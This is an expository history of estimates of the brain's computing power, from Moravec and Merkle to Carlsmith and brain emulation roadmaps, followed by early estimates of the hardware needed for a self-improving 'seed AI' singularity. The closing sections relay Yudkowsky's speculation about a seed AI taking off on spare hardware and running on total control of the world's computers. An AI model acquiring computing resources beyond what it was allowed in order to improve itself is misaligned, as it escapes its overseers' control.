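5. The brain uses about 25 watts (joules per second). Merkle rounded this down to 10 because a significant part of the energy does no useful computing. Dividing 10 by 5 × 10^-15 gives 2 × 10^15 one-millimeter jumps per second.

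The rounding in the last step lowers the answer, since the full 25 watts would allow 5 × 10^15 jumps, but Merkle's other choices raise it. He assumed a small node, and larger fibers and fibers without myelin use more energy. He considered the result a useful upper bound, unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

To compare this with his synapse count, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses. He could not find it in textbooks, so he estimated it from how fast people see. A person can recognize an image in about 100 milliseconds, and a signal takes about one millisecond to cross a synapse, so it can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. The signal travels about 100 millimeters, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little farther. That makes one synapse per millimeter, so one jump corresponds to about one synapse operation, and the brain can perform at most about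 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second. Merkle noted that this was only slightly below his other count of 10^16.

This last step is much weaker than the physics before it. Merkle counted the synapses that a signal crosses one after another, but axons branch, and a single impulse reaches many synapses at about the same time. His own figures show that the average spacing must be far shorter than a millimeter. A brain with 10^15 synapses a millimeter apart would need a billion kilometers of axon. Even at one micron thick, that axon would fill nearly 800 liters, and the brain's volume is about 1.5 liters. If synapses are closer together, an impulse causes more synapse operations per millimeter, and the limit on those operations rises. Merkle's calculation gives a limit on the total distance impulses can travel each second, but it doesn't confirm his synapse count.

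### Merkle's range

Merkle also made an estimate from the retina, much as Moravec had. He assumed the signal in each of the optic nerve's million fibers takes about 100 additions to compute and changes about 100 times a second, which makes 10^10 additions per second for the whole retina. He also assumed the brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina, so he estimated 10^12 to 10^14 additions per second for the brain.

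Merkle described this result as in good agreement with Moravec, whose estimate at the time was 10^13. The two estimates agreed again partly because their differences canceled out. Merkle's figure for the retina was ten times Moravec's, because he assumed 100 computations a second at each fiber and Moravec assumed ten. But Moravec's 1988 result requires a brain 10,000 times the size of the retina, the top of Merkle's range.

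From his three estimates, Merkle concluded that the brain's "raw computational power" is between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second. He did not explain why he left out the bottom of his retina range.

The operations at the top of this range are synapse events or one-millimeter jumps, while those at the bottom are additions. Merkle wrote that additions seemed "intuitively more powerful", so it was not surprising that the brain could do fewer of them. But he then ignored this difference when he predicted a desktop computer that would perform 10^25 gate operations per second and match the abilities of a billion to a trillion people. Dividing 10^25 by those numbers of people gives 10^16 and 10^13, the ends of his range. A gate is a circuit element that performs a single logical step, and adding two numbers takes many gates, so a machine that had to imitate the brain's additions would match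 far fewer people than he predicted.

### Bostrom's factor of a thousand

Bostrom used both kinds of estimate as the ends of a range. He thought the true value could not be much higher than his 10^17 but might be much lower. For the lower end he took Moravec's 10^14, because it came from a part of the nervous system whose work computers could already reproduce. He concluded that human-level intelligence probably requires between 10^14 and 10^17 ops. Very advanced optimization might reduce the requirement further, though probably not below about 10^14 for the first such machines.

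He attributed the thousandfold gap to the same redundancy he cited to defend scaling up from the retina. The upper figure assumes that every signal at every synapse carries its own 5 bits of useful information, but in a highly redundant brain most of those bits are repeats.

Bostrom also thought programmers might save this factor of a thousand by replacing thousand-neuron modules with efficient programs, which would cut the computation needed per neuron from a million operations per second to a thousand. His two explanations are consistent if a thousand neurons together do roughly the useful work of one, but he had no measurement of the brain's redundancy. He got the factor by dividing one estimate by the other, so any error in either, such as a firing rate that is too high, would look like redundancy.

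Even Bostrom's upper figure assumes a simplified neuron. He pointed out that neuroscientists can use unlimited computing power to model a single neuron's chemistry and electricity in detail. He thought it likely that most of this detail was inessential and that simple standardized elements could replace real neurons. He did consider the timing of signals, since whether a neuron fires can depend on exactly when its inputs arrive. His rate of 100 signals a second corresponds to time steps of 10 milliseconds. Steps of one millisecond, which he thought fine enough for nearly all purposes, would raise an unoptimized estimate tenfold. He kept his original figure because his other inputs seemed too high.

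In 2005 Bostrom added a comparison with a more detailed simulation. The Blue Brain project, run by IBM and the Swiss university EPFL, planned to simulate a column of 10,000 realistic neurons on a computer that performed 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Bostrom calculated that simulating the whole brain at this level of detail would need about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. He seems to have assumed ten billion neurons. With the 100 billion in his original estimate, the result would be 2 × 10^20, or about two thousand times his upper figure. He argued that the project's success would give hard evidence of an upper bound on the computing needed for human intelligence. The actual requirement could be lower, since the detail might be unnecessary.

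### Kurzweil's two figures of 2005

By 2005 Kurzweil had separated two goals that his earlier figure had not distinguished. He estimated that a machine would need 10^16 calculations per second to do what human brains in general can do, and 10^19 to copy one particular person, including that person's memories and personality.

The 10^16 looks like his figure from the 1990s, but he now had a different argument for it. He started from programs that reproduce the work of a brain region, as Moravec had, and he had two more regions to add to the retina:

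- Software by the auditory researcher Lloyd Watts could locate sounds about as well as people do. Watts estimated that this takes 10^11 calculations per second. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so Kurzweil multiplied by 1,000 and got 10^14.
- A simulation at the University of Texas reproduced the function of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. It needed about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that makes 10^15.

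Kurzweil then raised the estimate to 10^16 to be conservative. On the website for *The Singularity Is Near*, he acknowledged that some estimates were a hundred times lower. His figure therefore includes a margin of a factor of 10 to 100, and no calculation produces it directly.

These examples improve on Moravec's case, which relied on the retina alone. Kurzweil took their agreement as a sign that the approach works. But all three regions handle the senses or movement, so they give no estimate of the computing power needed for memory, language or planning. The result also depends heavily on the method of scaling. The cerebellum holds about three-quarters of the brain's neurons in a tenth of the brain's volume, according to a review of Kurzweil's later work, *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024). At 10^4 calculations per neuron, the cerebellum alone would need 7.5 × 10^14. Scaling up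 by volume, as Moravec did, would give 7.5 × 10^15 for the whole brain, while scaling by neuron count would give 10^15.

Kurzweil thought that copying a particular person might require a computer to simulate individual neurons and their parts. He reused his earlier product of neurons, connections and firing rate, which still came to about 10^16 signals per second. In 1992 he had counted one calculation per signal, but he now multiplied by 1,000 to include the complex interactions in the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. Tomaso Poggio, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had told him that a neuron might be more like a chip with the equivalent of thousands of logic gates than like a single switch. Kurzweil regarded 1,000 calculations per signal as a reasonable upper bound and wrote that most simulations used considerably fewer.

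Kurzweil's two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, as Bostrom's do, but for different reasons. Bostrom's lower figure leaves out repetition among neurons that an efficient program could do without, whereas Kurzweil's higher figure is larger mostly because it includes activity inside each neuron, which Bostrom's upper figure of 10^17 does not. If Kurzweil was right about the dendrites and that activity turned out to matter for intelligence in general, Bostrom's upper figure would be too low.

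### Counting functions and counting events

All these disagreements come from different choices about what to count. Moravec counted the functions that a piece of nervous tissue performs. Merkle's synapse and energy estimates, Bostrom's upper figure and Kurzweil's 10^19 come from counting physical events in the brain and assigning each one an amount of computation.

Kurzweil gave the example of an artificial pancreas, then in trials, which measures the sugar in a patient's blood and releases the right amount of insulin. Its designers did not have to simulate the cells of a real pancreas. Someone who counted the chemical events in those cells would greatly overestimate the computing power the device needs. Moravec had made the same point about brains in his reply to Sandberg.

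Counting signals can also underestimate the computing power needed. Kurzweil noted that a single transistor can multiply two numbers if it represents them as continuous levels of voltage or current, whereas a digital circuit needs thousands of transistors to do the same. If synapses or dendrites do something similar, a digital computer could need many steps to reproduce one event in the brain. Merkle's 10^16 is an upper limit only if one signal is equivalent to at most one operation, and Bostrom's 10^17 only if it is equivalent to at most five. Neither writer had evidence for his assumption.

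The two methods also assume different things about software. Counting functions assumes that programmers understand a brain region well enough to write an efficient program for it. Counting events assumes that they copy the brain's wiring without fully understanding it. Copying would take less insight and more hardware, but the programmers would still have to know which events matter.

The blog post *Will our children become cyborgs?* reports that Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) puts the brain at 10^14 calculations per second. This is a hundredth of his 2005 estimate and the same as Moravec's. Kurzweil adds that if this proves too low, computers will soon afterward be powerful enough to simulate the protein activity in every neuron.

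## How have the brain estimates held up?

The early range of 10^13 to 10^17 ops is still a reasonable guess at how much computing would be enough to do what a brain does. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 review for Open Philanthropy arrived at the same range from different inputs, so the agreement is partly luck. Nobody has narrowed it since. Estimates of the computing needed to copy the brain's biology go much higher, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published figures from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s.

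### The emulation roadmap of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, considered what it would take to scan a particular person's brain and run a software model that behaves essentially as that brain does. They called this an emulation rather than a simulation because the model has to reproduce the brain's internal workings as well as its outward behavior. Building one would require a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next.

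The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how finely the brain is divided into parts. For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of parts by the FLOP needed to update one part and by the number of updates per second. One kind of part in their table is a compartment, a small piece of a neuron that the model treats as a single unit.

| What the model tracks | Parts | FLOP per update | Updates per second | Total (FLOP/s) |
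|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| Firing of individual neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Also the chemicals in each compartment | 10^18 quantities | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| Also proteins and gene activity | 10^19 quantities | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
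| Also the states of protein complexes | 10^20 quantities | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| Also where in the cell everything is | 10^21 quantities | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| Individual molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

The total climbs by 28 powers of ten from the first row to the last. Twelve come from the growing number of parts and three from the extra work of updating each one. The other thirteen come from shorter time steps. A hundred updates a second are enough to follow the average activity of a group of neurons, but a model of single molecules needs steps of a millionth of a billionth of a second. (The row for individual neurons contains a slip, since its factors multiply to 10^19.)

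The right row depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation. One can predict what a computer program will do from its bits, without following the electric currents that represent them. This fails in a turbulent fluid, because small eddies keep changing the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the brain, like a computer, has a level below which the details stop mattering. If it has no such level, they wrote, emulation is infeasible.

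In an informal poll at a workshop they held on the subject in Oxford in 2007, most participants thought that an emulation would need a level of detail between the firing of individual neurons and the chemicals in each compartment, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two expected a simpler model to be enough, and two suspected that the first emulations might have to include protein complexes or even their locations. A later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute relied on this poll and centered its estimate on detailed electrical activity, at 10^22 FLOP/s. By the hardware trends of 2008, a million dollars would buy that much computing in 2033 at supercomputer prices, or in 2068 at the prices of ordinary computers.

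The poll's range lies entirely above the range of the early estimates. This doesn't refute the early estimates, because the poll's participants were estimating the computing power needed to copy a brain, while most of the early writers wanted a machine with a brain's abilities.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform, given the right software. The machine would not have to work like a brain. He compared the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when the only example is an old bridge across the same river. Counting its bricks can show that 100,000 are enough, but not the minimum needed. Carlsmith, whose background was in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

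He gave the most weight to the "mechanistic" method, which adds up the computing needed to model the signals between cells. It leaves out anything inside a cell that does not affect the signals the cell sends. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second.
2. In the simplest model, a signal raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes one addition. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, to leave room for complications such as the gradual opening and closing of the channels that let ions into the cell. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
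3. Each of the 10^11 neurons also has to "decide" whether to fire. This takes about 100 FLOP/s in a very simple artificial neuron, and about a million in the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents across a neuron's membrane. The result is again 10^13 to 10^17.
4. Learning probably needs no more than this, partly because many of the changes involved are slow.
5. Other kinds of signaling, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, add little. They are slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant to the brain's tasks.

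Carlsmith rounded the total to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. He admitted that his low and high values were "neither principled nor fully independent", so the matching ranges in the second and third steps are not separate confirmations.

His firing rates are much lower than those of the early writers. He relied mainly on a 2003 calculation by Lennie, who used the energy cost of nerve impulses to estimate that neurons in the cortex fire about 0.16 times a second on average. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body does. Merkle had assumed 10, and Bostrom and Kurzweil had assumed 100 or more. Putting Carlsmith's rates into their calculations lowers all of them:

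| Estimate | Original result (ops) | With 0.1 to 1 signals per second (ops) |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle's synapse count | 10^16 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 1992 and 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Bostrom's upper figure | 2.5 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, detailed simulation | 10^19 | 10^16 to 10^17 |

Carlsmith's range reaches 10^17 FLOP/s because he allowed up to 100 FLOP per signal, while most of the early counts allowed one or five. The early writers probably counted too many signals, and they may have allowed too little computation for each.

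Carlsmith's estimate also depends on computing only when a signal arrives. Sandberg and Bostrom's model of individual neurons updates every synapse a thousand times a second, although at Carlsmith's rates a synapse receives a signal only once every one to ten seconds. Carlsmith calculated that updating every synapse each millisecond would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Much of the gap between his range and the roadmap's figure therefore comes from how often the program updates each synapse.

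Moravec used the "functional" method. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith's summary of his own findings, scaled up Moravec's retina figure by factors of a thousand to a million, which gave 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second. But deep neural networks that predict the retina's output on natural images seemed to need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, and scaling those up gave 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith was very unsure of these figures and thought the networks might use far more computation than the task requires.

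Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computing power from the visual cortex. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognize. His middle case assumes that a classifier as good as a person would need 100 times as much, and that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain. That implies 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain. Other assumptions gave 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He called his inputs "very made-up", so the method mainly shows that the mechanistic range is not obviously too low.

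Like Merkle's estimate, the "limit" method starts from energy, but it uses the least energy that physics allows instead of the energy a nerve impulse consumes. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. With the brain's 20 watts, an ideal computer could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, which would allow about 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased eight bits. Matching the brain could require more, because in theory a system can do complicated computations while erasing very few bits. Most of the evidence that the brain stays below this figure comes from expert opinion and from how much energy its cells waste.

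Finally, the "communication" method infers the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain does this no better than a V100, a graphics chip that then cost about $10,000. If the brain's computing power is also comparable to the chip's, 10^14 FLOP/s or less would be enough to match it. A conversion by AI Impacts gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate and gave the method little weight.

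Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and he put the chance that they require more than 10^21 at under 10%. He found the arguments for figures below his mechanistic range stronger than those for figures above it. Neurons are noisy and redundant, for example, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch. His two probabilities are still compatible with a 40% chance that the answer lies between 10^15 and 10^21.

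### The case for much higher figures

The high estimates that Carlsmith lists include one of about 10^21 FLOP/s, which the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers made in 2015. Dettmers objected to treating a neuron as a device that only adds up its inputs. Its dendrites can produce electrical spikes of their own, which strengthen the signals in neighboring branches. He therefore compared a neuron to a convolutional network, a type of AI program that recognizes images by passing them through layers of filters, and estimated the size of the filters from the shape of the dendrites. Most of his total came from the cerebellum. He considered his estimate a lower bound because it left out the work of proteins and genes, and he concluded that a singularity in this century was unlikely.

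Dendrites do seem to be highly active, since one set of measurements in living brains found five to ten times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell body. But Dettmers also wrote that most neurons fire 50 to 1,000 times a second, far more than the brain's energy supply could sustain. His comparison with a convolutional network does not show that a model requiring less computation would fail.

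Beniaguev and colleagues tested a similar idea more directly in 2020. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer simulation of one neuron from the cortex and trained neural networks to predict its output to the millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers, but a single hidden layer was enough when they removed the effect of NMDA receptors, whose response depends on the voltage around them. Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate, a whole brain with 10^11 neurons would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

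This figure is a fifth of the roadmap's 10^22 for electrical activity within neurons. That is unsurprising, since the network was imitating a simulation at roughly that level of detail. The experiment confirms that copying a neuron's electrical behavior takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't show that the brain's abilities depend on copying it so exactly. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might do as well.

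Carlsmith added that a system can be hard to predict without being able to do much. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer that predicts its path. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested addressing this objection by trying to teach a single living neuron a task that requires a network of this size, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figures.

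Dario Amodei, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, gave a reason to expect dendrites to add less. Each branch of a dendrite combines some of the neuron's inputs and passes on a result, and a dendritic tree can't have more of these junctions than it has inputs. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and each more complicated operation takes 10. A neuron that adds up all its inputs and then decides whether to fire needs 1,010 FLOP. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own complicated operation, raises this to 1,120. Even one such operation for every input would raise the total only about elevenfold.

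The argument works best for a program that updates every input at every time step. Carlsmith assumed a program that computes only when signals arrive. If that program had to update the dendritic branches continuously, they could multiply the computation required by 100 or 1,000. He regarded dendrites as probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation is needed to model when neurons fire.

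Researchers can check how much biological detail matters in some small circuits. About 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives produce the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles. Fairly simple models reproduce these rhythms, and very different combinations of synapse strengths and neuron properties produce nearly the same ones. An engineer who wanted only the rhythms might not have to model neurons at all. But Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, told Open Philanthropy that its biological details also help it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models can't do. A program can therefore leave out much of the biology once someone knows what the circuit does, but it is easy to overlook some of its functions. For most of the brain, nobody understands those functions well enough to say which details can be left out.

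### Memory and communication

Expressing an estimate as a single figure in ops means assuming that the processor always has the data it needs when it needs them. Carlsmith stated this assumption explicitly and warned that his figures don't show whether a particular computer could match a brain. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, for example, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the brain's wiring at every time step.

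Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a model of individual neurons would need 8,000 terabytes of memory. This is 80 times Moravec's figure for the brain, because they assumed ten times as many synapses and eight bytes for each instead of one. Adding voltages and currents to the model multiplies the processing in their table by 10,000 but raises the memory only to 10,000 terabytes. On these figures, memory is the easier requirement to meet as the model becomes more detailed. Fast access to the data is harder to achieve. They found that the memory a dollar buys grew tenfold every 4.8 years, while access time took 18.9 years to improve as much. They expected this to favor machines with many processors, each with its own memory, but those processors would have to exchange signals.

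Engineers measure that ability in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The test times a computer as it searches a huge random network, following links from point to point. In the brain the points are neurons and the links are synapses, so AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* counts each signal at a synapse as one traversed link:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 signals per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

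In November 2014 the fastest computer on this test, the Sequoia supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just inside the range. The comparison is rough because a neuron has thousands of connections, while a point in the test network has about 32, and because the estimate leaves out all communication inside neurons. On the other hand, the random test network is probably harder to search than a brain, where more of the connections may be local.

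The estimate uses the same multiplication as the early synapse counts, with lower firing rates, so it is not independent evidence about how many signals the brain sends. Its advantage is that it uses a measure on which computers can be tested and doesn't require a guess at how much computation each signal represents. Converting the result to FLOP/s does require such a guess. AI Impacts used the ratio in eight supercomputers, which had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, and got about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. But that ratio reflects how engineers chose to build those machines, and brains may divide their resources very differently.

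### Recent neuroscience

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports both sides of the argument about single neurons. The review *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) cites Beniaguev and colleagues' result, which it now gives as five to eight layers, as evidence that a real neuron does much more than an artificial one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes a similar case based on how dendrites keep groups of inputs partly separate. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) cites the same single-neuron findings but notes that models can usefully treat neurons as simple on-off units. None of these discussions shows how much of a neuron's complexity the brain's abilities depend on.

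The best new evidence for a low figure comes from recordings of whole populations of neurons. In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, Lynn (2025) predicted whether a neuron fires using only a weighted sum of the other neurons' signals. This model is the simple artificial neuron that Dettmers considered inadequate. In recordings of 1,485 neurons from a mouse's hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, the model needed 214 inputs for the typical neuron and explained over 90% of the variability in its activity. In the visual cortex, it needed 108 inputs and explained 91%. The model also predicted nearly all the correlations among groups of three, four and five neurons, although Lynn had not fitted it to them.

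Lynn's model allows a rough estimate of the brain's computing power, though he did not make one. Adding up a neuron's 214 inputs in each of the recording's 0.03-second time windows takes about 7,000 additions a second. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 7 × 10^14 additions a second, close to Carlsmith's 10^15.

There are good reasons not to take this as confirmation. The model predicts a neuron's activity from that of other neurons in the same time window, and some of them may predict it only because they respond to the same things. The model doesn't learn, and nobody has shown that a network of such units could do what a mouse does. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, where researchers can record from the entire brain, the model explained only 62% of the variability.

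The roundworm also suggests that computing power alone is not enough to simulate a brain. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith was writing, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of conditions, and a lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

For human brains, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* still describes the hardware requirements as "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. It gives the 2008 roadmap's range as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, excluding the roadmap's estimate for simulating individual molecules. Those figures cover only running an emulation. Fitting the model to measurements of a real brain could also take a lot of computing.

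## How much computing was the singularity itself thought to need?

Early writers disagreed about the take-off threshold even more than about the brain's computing power. Most of the estimates came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (founded in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He thought a self-improving program might need anything from a tenth of a brain's computing power to a hundred times as much, and his figures from 1999 to 2001 included 10^15 and 10^17 ops. Kurzweil, thinking of the combined power of all human brains, used 10^26. Nobody had a self-improving program to measure, so most of these figures were an estimate of the brain's computing power multiplied by a guess.

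### Intelligence, efficiency and power

Yudkowsky's account began as a reply to the philosopher Max More. In Hanson's 1998 discussion of the singularity, More had no doubt that people would achieve human-level AI, but he doubted that it would lead immediately to drastically superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, answered by describing how a "seed AI" would develop. A seed AI is a program that starts out less able than a person but can improve itself, including its ability to improve itself. He described its progress with three quantities:

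- Power is the raw computing available to the program. In the short term it is constant or has a definite maximum, even if that maximum is the whole Internet.
- Efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets out of a given amount of power.
- Intelligence depends on power and efficiency. It also raises efficiency, since a more intelligent program can optimize its own code better.

A gain in intelligence therefore brings a gain in efficiency, which brings a further gain in intelligence. If each gain produces another half as large, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds 2, so the program's improvement levels off. Yudkowsky called this a bottleneck. If each gain produces another at least as large, the improvement sustains itself. He called the point where this begins the "Transcend Point", which corresponds to the moment when k passed one in Fermi's pile.

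He expected the program to then reach a "Singularity Point", where it would be intelligent enough to increase its power as well as its efficiency, for example by designing better circuits.

Yudkowsky thought a program would probably reach the Transcend Point when it understood its own architecture, or overall design. It could then write new abilities for itself instead of only optimizing the parts it already had. His precedent was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done well at tasks from game-playing to chip design but could not program itself for new subjects. Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would get stuck at the same point.

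This makes the Transcend Point mainly a matter of software. But Yudkowsky also wrote that it "almost certainly requires a basic minimum of power", and that raw power might influence the outcome as much as all the complexities of architecture. He could not give a fixed minimum, because it depends on who writes the program. He thought a vastly superhuman intelligence might be able to write a program that starts a singularity on a Mac Plus, a home computer from 1986, but that it was improbable any human or seed AI could.

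A program with too little computing power could get stuck at almost any level, including the human one. Yudkowsky admitted that this lent some support to More's doubt. People all have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might mean that every kind of mind gets stuck there. Yudkowsky answered that people don't redesign their own brains. Genes determine the brain's architecture, and that process doesn't improve when a person gets smarter, so the human level is weak evidence of where a program that redesigns itself would stop. He also expected a machine with all human abilities to be a better programmer than its makers, because it would combine those abilities with a computer's speed and precision.

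Yudkowsky suggested that a program at a bottleneck might still get past it by taking longer to search more widely for improvements, in effect trading a tenfold loss of speed for a tenfold gain in power. This wouldn't necessarily help if the cause of the bottleneck lay deep in the program's architecture.

### A hundred brains or a tenth of one

Yudkowsky then asked how much power it would take to create a seed AI, and described two possibilities.

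In the wasteful case, even a "crude and almost unconscious version" needs as much computing as a hundred brains. Nobody knew how the brain wires itself or what architecture the genes give it, so a human imitation might be very inefficient. It might use 10% of the Internet of 2018, plus a penalty for spreading one program over many separate computers, and still run very slowly. But once it reached the Transcend Point, it would have a lot of computing power in reserve. By the time it was as efficient as a brain, its old level of intelligence would take up only 1% of its hardware, leaving 99% for becoming more intelligent. Later writers call such a reserve a hardware overhang.

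In the efficient case, human programmers do better than evolution did, and a seed AI reaches human-equivalent ability with a tenth of the brain's computing power. It could perhaps run on the Internet of 1998, or on a single supercomputer around 2018. Yudkowsky used "human-equivalent" here to mean that the program would have only part of human thought and would make up for the rest with a computer's advantages. With no computing power in reserve, it might stay at the human level for years, through two or three more doublings of computing power, though he put the upper limit at ten years.

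So the program that needs a thousand times more hardware to get started is also the one that would take off faster.

Together, the two cases imply that the Internet's power doubles every 18 months. If a hundred brains amount to 10% of the Internet of 2018, the whole Internet amounts to a thousand brains. If a tenth of a brain would roughly fill the Internet of 1998, the Internet's power grows ten-thousandfold in twenty years. Yudkowsky therefore seems to have used the usual figure for Moore's law and a rough idea of the Internet's size. He had no comparable basis for the factors of a hundred and a tenth, and he presented both as possibilities.

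In the efficient case, his ten-year limit allows a wide range of computing power. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years, so a program that started with a tenth of a brain's power could have the power of ten brains before it took off.

### Yudkowsky's figures from 1998 to 2001

Over the next three years Yudkowsky gave several more specific answers, nearly all in messages to the Extropians mailing list. They are hard to compare because some are about the hardware programmers need to develop an AI, and others are about the hardware on which a finished seed AI could take off.

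| Date | Hardware | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 | The power of one brain, or a substantial fraction of the existing Internet | Developing a superhuman AI and running it |
| February 1999 | One supercomputer in 2020 at the earliest, a cluster in 2010, or the existing Internet if it could act as one machine | Running a seed AI |
| July 1999 | 10^17 ops | Running a human-level AI |
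| April 2000 | 10^15 FLOP/s and at least 10^12 bytes of memory | Reaching a singularity |
| May 2001 | The existing Internet | Take-off of a finished seed AI |
| August 2001 | 32 processors at 2 GHz (a number he made up) | Starting development |

In September 1998 Yudkowsky thought that with computing power equal to the brain's and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have a superhuman AI running within five years. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. With substantially less power than a brain, he thought he would probably need ten years. He concluded that the world's existing computers were enough and that "we passed the point of no return in 1996". The only support he offered for the five- and ten-year estimates was confidence in his own design.

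Yudkowsky gave the February 1999 dates in reply to another list member, Jeff Davis, who had asked whether anyone could build a self-enhancing AI with existing hardware. Yudkowsky said it was literally possible, if he had total control of every computer on the planet and enough time to write the software. In practice, he said, the Internet would have to work as a single parallel processor, and the technology for that did not exist. The best he had seen was Beowulf, a way of linking ordinary computers into a cluster. Even with something much better, his plan would work only if the early stages of the AI could write software for such a network better than people could.

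He gave no number of operations for these dates, but in July he put the requirement at 10^17 ops, which is consistent with them. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 ops, according to Bostrom. Reaching 10^17 from there takes 16 doublings, or 24 years at 18 months each, which gives a date around the end of 2021.

Yudkowsky's claim about the Internet is harder to reconcile with 10^17 ops. Bostrom also mentioned a project that aimed to get 10^13 ops from the home computers of a hundred thousand volunteers, or 10^8 from each. At that rate, 10^17 ops would take a billion computers, more than the world then had, while 10^16 would take a hundred million and 10^15 ten million. Even without losses from slow connections, the Internet of the late 1990s could have been enough only if Yudkowsky's lower figures were right.

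The July figure came up in an argument with Paul Hughes, who had objected that nobody could say what a human-level AI needs when nobody had built one. Hughes wrote that until someone proved otherwise, such an AI would have to equal the complexity of the brain. Yudkowsky argued that much of the brain's complexity is unnecessary, but that evolution can't remove it because no series of small, useful changes leads to the simpler design. He compared it to the blind spot in the retina. The next day he added that he had designed an AI and so had "some kind of vague idea" of what it would take. Programmers have to estimate the hardware a program needs before they write it, since the hardware they can get affects the design.

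Hughes answered that no one could prove a design worked until someone built it, and suggested a smaller test. He asked what Yudkowsky's design could do on a Pentium III, an ordinary processor of the day, if Yudkowsky was right, and whether it could match an ant or a chicken. Success would be good evidence that the design needed only a faster computer to reach human-level AI. This was the most useful proposal in the exchange, because it would have replaced the guess about software with a measurement.

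### Blue Gene and the figure of 10^15

In December 1999 the list discussed Blue Gene, a supercomputer IBM planned to build to study protein folding. It would have 1,048,576 processors and run at 10^15 ops. Dan Hook pointed out that this was only a hundredth of the 10^17 that various people estimated for the brain. He thought the hardware was arriving faster than the software.

By then Yudkowsky had given up the idea of running a seed AI across the Internet and hoped to rent Blue Gene or something like it. He explained in his strategy document *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) that a program spread over the public's computers would be a tempting target for regulation and protest, and that too many other things could go wrong.

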